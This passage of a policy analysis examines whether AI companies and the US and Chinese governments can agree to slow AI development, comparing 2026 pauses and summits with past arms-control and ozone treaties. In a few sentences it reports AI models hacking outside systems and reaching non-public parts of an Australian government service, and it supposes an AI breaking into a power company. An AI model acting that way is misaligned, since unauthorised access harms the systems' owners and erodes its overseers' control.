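### Comparing the record with the five answers

The main steps of 2026 fall into a pattern:

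| Step | Joint or alone? | Direct effect on speed | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Joint, but only by employees | None | None |
| OpenAI's first pause, August | Alone | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | None |
| Endorsements of pacing, September | Separate statements | None | Embarrassment |
| Anthropic's evaluators, September | Alone | Little | Evaluators may report a breach |
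| OpenAI's second pause, September | Alone | 11 days | None |
| White House accord, September | Joint | Little | None in law |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November | Alone | At least six weeks | None |
| Anthropic's waiting period, November | Alone | Under 14 days for each model | None |

Each company that stopped or delayed work did so on its own, and none of the companies' joint agreements limited how fast they developed AI. The pessimists expected joint agreements to demand little of the companies, and the 2026 accord supports that prediction. They can also cite the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to stop under dangerous conditions but kept the right to decide when those conditions applied.

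AI companies have not agreed on a joint limit to how fast they develop AI, which is what pessimists about cooperation predict. Competition law weakens this evidence because it discourages such agreements, so even companies that badly wanted a limit might not have agreed on one. The pessimists' case would be much stronger if Congress passed an exemption and the companies still signed nothing.

The solo delays are harder to explain with a simple prisoner's dilemma, but richer racing models allow for them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can use part of its lead to take more care, and Anthropic's delay is shorter than the lead Anthropic claims companies typically have. Fudenberg and Koh's model also predicts short pauses. Six weeks of security work is well within the 1.8-year limit in their example, so a company could choose such a delay for profit alone.

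Events also happened in the order that the fourth answer predicts, with new evidence of danger coming before restraint. OpenAI first paused after an accident and a warning about its next model, and Amodei called for pacing after AI had begun to speed up its own development. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, matched firms that think the danger is high enough pace together for as long as the danger lasts. The known pauses all came from two companies, at different times, and lasted weeks. What has happened so far looks closer to Gan's prediction that rivals follow a company's restraint only part of the way, though three months is too short to be sure.

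The companies made conditional promises and asked for verification before accepting burdensome constraints together, as a supporter of the fifth answer would have expected. Anthropic's evaluators are the first part of a verification system in use, but they can verify only Anthropic's conduct. Until competitors give evaluators the same access, nobody can confirm that a joint slowdown is real. The accord's outside auditors might develop into a system for doing this if the companies agreed on a common standard for them at their regular meetings.

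There is less support for the first two answers. The lead changed often enough in 2025 and 2026 that the companies had reason to agree on lasting rules before anyone knew who would win, but they signed no binding ones. The accord has the same terms for all six companies and includes no side payment to whichever had the most to lose. According to the second answer, a leader would ask for limits only if the others paid it. Yet critics who thought Anthropic was ahead in September pointed out that it was proposing limits. Either the company expected to benefit from them in some other way, or it feared the danger more than a selfish leader would.

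### Why the companies acted

Fear of regulation explains a lot of the timing. The September endorsements came 51 days before the midterm elections. At the time, legislators were pressing the House leadership to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Signing a voluntary accord a few weeks later would fit the same plan.

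Anthropic announced its longest delay, of six weeks, almost four weeks after the election. If the election had been the only reason, the companies should have lost interest by then. However, the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, so the threat of regulation had grown. One reader of the LessWrong post noticed that the delay would end at about the time the new Congress took its seats. The timing is therefore consistent with both explanations.

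The companies also compete for researchers, many of whom care about safety. Siddiqui reports that former researchers published warnings and employees resigned before OpenAI changed its tone. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practices, and he calls this a "Race to the Top".

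Such a race can make selfish companies safer without any agreement. Suppose a safety practice costs a company 10 a year and attracts researchers worth 15 from a competitor. A selfish company adopts it, and the competitor copies it to stop losing staff. Neither then gains researchers from the other, but neither drops the practice, because that would save 10 and lose researchers worth 15. If the practice cost 20, neither company would adopt it. Competition for staff can therefore more easily lead companies to hire evaluators and publish risk reports than to accept the greater cost of a long delay in training.

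In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that by staying at the frontier to set an example on safety, Anthropic also pushes its competitors to build superintelligence sooner. He thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are far from good enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. He also says that a company can get others to improve their safety practices without being ahead, which weakens his reason for staying at the frontier.

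OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to pause. Liu reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 18 per cent to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 while its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and that Anthropic's revenue was above $11.5 billion. Some Chinese commenters suspected that "paused for safety" might become a standard excuse for a disappointing training run. Siddiqui notes that demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position gives up less by pausing, because it can use the idle chips to serve customers.

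OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face incident is more revealing. According to Basu, The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, private warnings were not enough to slow the company, and it acted only after an accident that brought public anger and an investigation, which looks like self-interest. But an accident is better evidence of danger than a warning, so executives who cared about the public might also have changed their minds then.

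There is also evidence of concern beyond self-protection. In the passages of the second essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and he says that complying with a safety law shouldn't protect a company from liability. A company that wanted rules only for its own protection would instead welcome a weak federal law that replaced stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei's positions would cost Anthropic money only if Congress adopted them.

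Afterimage, another reader of the LessWrong post, expects Amodei to keep his word for now because faking a pause would sacrifice the company's reputation for a very small gain. The temptation would come in the last few months before superintelligence, when the prize was close and reputation would soon matter little. If so, honest behaviour in 2026 is poor evidence of what any company would do then. The pessimists make the same point about repeated games in which both sides can foresee the end.

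A nearer test is due in January. If Anthropic's security work isn't finished and a competitor has pulled ahead, Amodei's promise to extend the delay will conflict with the company's commercial interest, and shareholders can now watch the share price while he decides. A long extension in those circumstances would be hard to attribute to the elections, recruitment or a shortage of chips. If Anthropic resumes on schedule with its competitors still behind, outsiders will learn much less, since a company that cared only about profit could have done the same.

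## What states have agreed to and done

Unlike companies, states can agree to limit the pace of AI development without worrying about competition law, and they have been signing treaties with their rivals for decades. The record of three of those treaties, on the ozone layer, nuclear missiles and biological weapons, helps in judging what the United States and China have agreed on AI.

### An ozone treaty that paid for itself

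Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to stop using them altogether.

In 1988, the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost. For the United States, this was close to a harmony game, in which a player does best by cooperating whatever the others do. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), compares these figures with estimates for the Kyoto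 Protocol on climate change, which the United States never ratified. Those estimates put the American costs at $325 billion and the benefits at $12 billion.

Countries with less to gain from the Montreal Protocol could have stayed out and sold CFCs to everyone else. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that trade restrictions prevented this. Members could not trade CFCs, or certain products containing them, with countries outside the treaty, so every new member made it more expensive to stay out.

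Suppose a country has ten trading partners, and giving up CFCs costs it 10. If it joins the treaty, it also loses trade worth 2 with each partner outside. If it stays out, it loses trade worth 2 with each partner inside. With seven partners inside, joining costs 16 and staying out costs 14, so the country stays out. Once an eighth partner joins, those two costs swap, and the country joins too, even if it doesn't care about ozone.

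The parties to the Montreal Protocol knew their relative positions. A few American and European companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, was well placed to sell substitutes. Poorer countries wanted help with the cost of switching. In 1990, the parties set up a three-year fund of $160 million and agreed to add up to $80 million if more countries joined, chiefly China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

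Violations of the Montreal Protocol can be detected by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas the treaty bans, had been rising since about 2012. A year later, others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell quickly. Detection took about six years, which the treaty could survive because the ozone layer changes slowly and making CFC-11 gives no one a decisive lead over rivals.

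The American decision supports the fourth answer, that shared danger makes restraint rational. The fund and the trade restrictions support the second and fifth answers, because other countries agreed only when they were offered payment or threatened with exclusion.

### Missiles that satellites could count

The Soviet Union and the United States signed their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles in May 1972, after two and a half years of talks known as SALT. An interim agreement froze the number of launchers for five years, leaving the United States with 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. A separate treaty restricted missile defences.

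Each side knew roughly how its forces compared with the other's. The Soviet Union had more launchers, while the United States had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. They accepted unequal numbers because their strengths differed, as expected if the second answer is right. Neither gave up much that it already had, but both gave up the option of defending their whole country against missiles.

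The American and Soviet arms control agreements relied on satellites to check compliance. Satellites could spot missile silos, which are large and take many months to build, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defences didn't allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation until 1989, when it admitted it and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States had time to argue because a single radar could not have won a nuclear war.

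This is the best historical support for the fifth answer, but it also shows the weakness of limiting only what satellites can see. Satellites could count launchers but not the warheads inside. By 1975, the United States had put three warheads on each of 550 missiles, so its 1,054 land-based launchers could carry 2,154 warheads without breaking the limit. The SALT II treaty of 1979 dealt with this by counting every launcher for a missile type as carrying several warheads if even one missile of that type had been tested with them. The US Senate never approved SALT II, but both countries largely kept to its limits until 1986.

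### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, a month before the missile agreements. It bans making and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States gave up very little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. The Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that employed tens of thousands of people.

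In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments strongly suspected a biological weapons programme but learned its scale only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, more than 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. By comparison, in the fifth answer's first example, a patient party cheats if its rival needs more than 13 months to notice.

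Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union knew much about the other's biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. This ignorance may have made it easier to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, but it also gave Soviet officials a reason to break it. It differs from the first answer's veil of uncertainty, so the case is little help in judging whether a veil produces agreement. The case is strong evidence for the fifth answer, because a convention without checks failed to restrain a state that wanted the weapons.

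Later negotiators tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, saying it would put national security and companies' confidential information at risk. This is the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe.

### Xi's visit to Washington

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were mismatched, with the United States sending technical experts and China sending political and foreign-policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reports that little further cooperation followed.

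China and the United States began a new dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Expectations for Xi's state visit later that month were low. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same.

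After Xi's visit, the two governments published similar statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would meet again by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council announced the same two steps but called the technology AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the AI steps among eight outcomes, which also include tariff cuts. It also reports that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

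Neither text limits what either country may build. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. But it quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who sees the working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability more durable.

### What the incident channel can do

In a close precedent from the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. They signed limits on missiles eight months later, so a channel of this kind can come shortly before real constraints. But they had set up their first hotline in 1963, nine years before those limits.

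The 1971 agreement set out which events called for a warning, but no equivalent has been published for the AI channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said who will staff the channel, which incidents count or what should happen after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

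That danger gives even a selfish state a reason to use the channel. Suppose an American AI system accidentally breaks into a Chinese power company. Reporting it would do the American government 2 units of harm, through embarrassment and exposed weaknesses. Staying silent would do it 100 units of harm if China traced the intrusion and treated it as an attack. The government should report the incident if it thinks the chance of this is above 2 per cent. States therefore have more reason to report incidents that the other side would probably discover than those they could hide.

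A government also has to know about an incident before it can report it. In June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but its government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A hotline between governments would have shortened that delay only if companies also had to alert their own governments quickly.

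### The meeting in Shenzhen

The two leaders met again on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The plan did not commit either country to slowing AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue didn't mention testing.

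Trump told NBC after the meeting that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also quotes him as saying the same day that he opposed strong AI regulations and wouldn't allow them. This was a small change from September, when he had wanted no new guardrails.

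The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military operation and that AI should not carry out such operations autonomously (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He added that this had "nothing to do with competition", which helps explain why they could agree on it. Neither country has to give up a commercial product or its place in the AI race, and neither wants its own weapons to start a war by mistake.

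As with the Biological Weapons Convention, nobody has described a way to verify compliance with the understanding. An observer who sees a missile launch can't tell whether an officer made the decision or approved a machine's recommendation within two seconds. A state would probably keep the rule as long as it distrusted its own AI systems. If it came to believe that autonomous weapons would win a war, only its promise would keep it from breaking the rule.

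Competition over chips continued throughout. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent. Bessent also argued that American companies had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This is a version of the argument that slowing down would hand China the lead.

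So far, the two states have chosen constraints from the top of the earlier ranking. They have agreed to report incidents and restrict one military use, and have discussed testing. They have not addressed speed, computing power or moratoriums. Self-interested states would make these choices, but so would cautious officials just starting to negotiate.

### China's official response

Since American company leaders called for slower AI development in September, the Chinese government has neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace in its main public statements on governing AI. When asked on 28 September whether talks between two countries were enough to govern AI worldwide, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and would keep talking to the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with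 U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI under human control and should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", as Xinhua reported in *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts* (2026). Xi asked in Shenzhen for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

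China may sound more willing to cooperate because it is more worried, but a country that is behind has reason to want limits even if it sees no danger. China also has more potential allies at the United Nations than it would in a private negotiation with the United States. An offer to limit its own largest training runs would be better evidence that it is worried than another call for shared rules.

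### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

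The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The conference decides by consensus, so either country can block a result it dislikes. Both can expect military gains from autonomous weapons and would find it hard to check whether a rival's drone was choosing its own targets. This fits the third and fifth answers.

The decision still has some value for weaker states. If they expect to face these weapons but cannot afford the best ones, they gain from a common rule, as followers do in the four-developer example. But they have nothing like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions to penalize a powerful state that stays out.

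### How far the old treaties resemble AI

Giving up CFCs was cheap because companies could replace them. AI has no obvious substitute, and both countries expect large gains from it. The Montreal Protocol was estimated to cost the United States $21 billion in 1985 prices, or a little over $60 billion in today's money. If slower AI development reduced American output by 1 per cent, it would cost about $300 billion a year. A self-interested government would accept that only if it believed the danger was very large. It would also have to believe that waiting reduced the danger, and AI has no agreed counterpart to the measurements that linked CFCs to ozone loss.

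Private companies own most of the computing power used for frontier AI in the United States, and they use it to serve customers as well as to train new models. Missiles, by contrast, brought no profits, and two governments controlled all the important ones. In this respect, AI is more like biology, where the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons and a civilian organisation could hide a military programme.

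Supporters of an AI treaty reply that the hardware can be counted. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and a large data centre needs so much electricity and cooling that satellites can find it. Like a missile silo, a data centre is easy to find but hard to see into, and the missile agreements worked without inspectors entering the silos. On this view, the two countries could start by counting chips and leave software for later.

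This is a good argument for large sites, but the history of warheads suggests how such a limit would fail. If both countries froze their stock of chips but better methods doubled what each chip could achieve every year, the same chips would do eight times as much after three years. Negotiators could copy the SALT II counting rule by assuming that every large site uses the best known methods and lowering the permitted number of chips as those methods improve. Each country would then have to give up computing power regularly, which is harder to accept than a freeze.

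Counting chips also doesn't show who is using them. The November US rules had to cover rented chips because a Chinese company can train a model on chips it rents in a data centre abroad. Limits based on location would also require customer records.

Chips could also serve the purpose that trade restrictions served for ozone. Barrett's mechanism depends on a country regaining trade when it joins. American export controls don't give China that incentive, since no safety measure that China adopts would lift them. If the United States sold China better chips in return for verified limits, relaxing the controls would act as a side payment. Suppose a mutual limit is worth 5 to the United States and −2 to China, while the chip sale is worth 3 to China and −3 to the United States, which loses some of its advantage. With the limit and the sale combined, the United States gains 2 and China gains 1,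 so both sign.

This offer may lose value if China catches up in chipmaking. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it is allowed to buy, because it was building its own supply, though he thought it was many years behind. As with the side payments in the second answer, delivering the chips in instalments would be safer than delivering them all in advance, and each delivery could depend on a successful inspection.

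### What would be evidence of a shared constraint

A useful next step would be for states to declare their data centres above, say, 100 megawatts and agree on a maximum size for any training run over the next six months. Each would let the other choose a few sites and check their electricity use and customer records. Satellites could look for undeclared sites.

The limit would have to be low enough to stop a training run that at least one side had already planned. Otherwise it would resemble the American decision to give up biological weapons, which was a small sacrifice because the weapons seemed unnecessary. The strongest evidence would be one country keeping to the limit after discovering that it could overtake the other by breaking it. A smaller but encouraging sign would be one country using the incident channel to warn the other about an accident that the other had not noticed and probably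 never would have.

The United States might add chip controls to have something to trade in negotiations, so more controls would not by themselves show that a shared constraint is impossible. It would be stronger evidence against one if either China or the United States offered limits with inspections and the other refused to discuss them. A state might refuse inspections for fear of spying, but refusing a limit that both sides could check from outside would be harder to excuse. The clearest evidence against a working constraint would be the discovery of a large data centre that a state had left out of its declaration.

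Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could agree there on which incidents require a warning and how soon it must come. Such an agreement would make the channel more useful, but it would not yet require either country to give up a training run.
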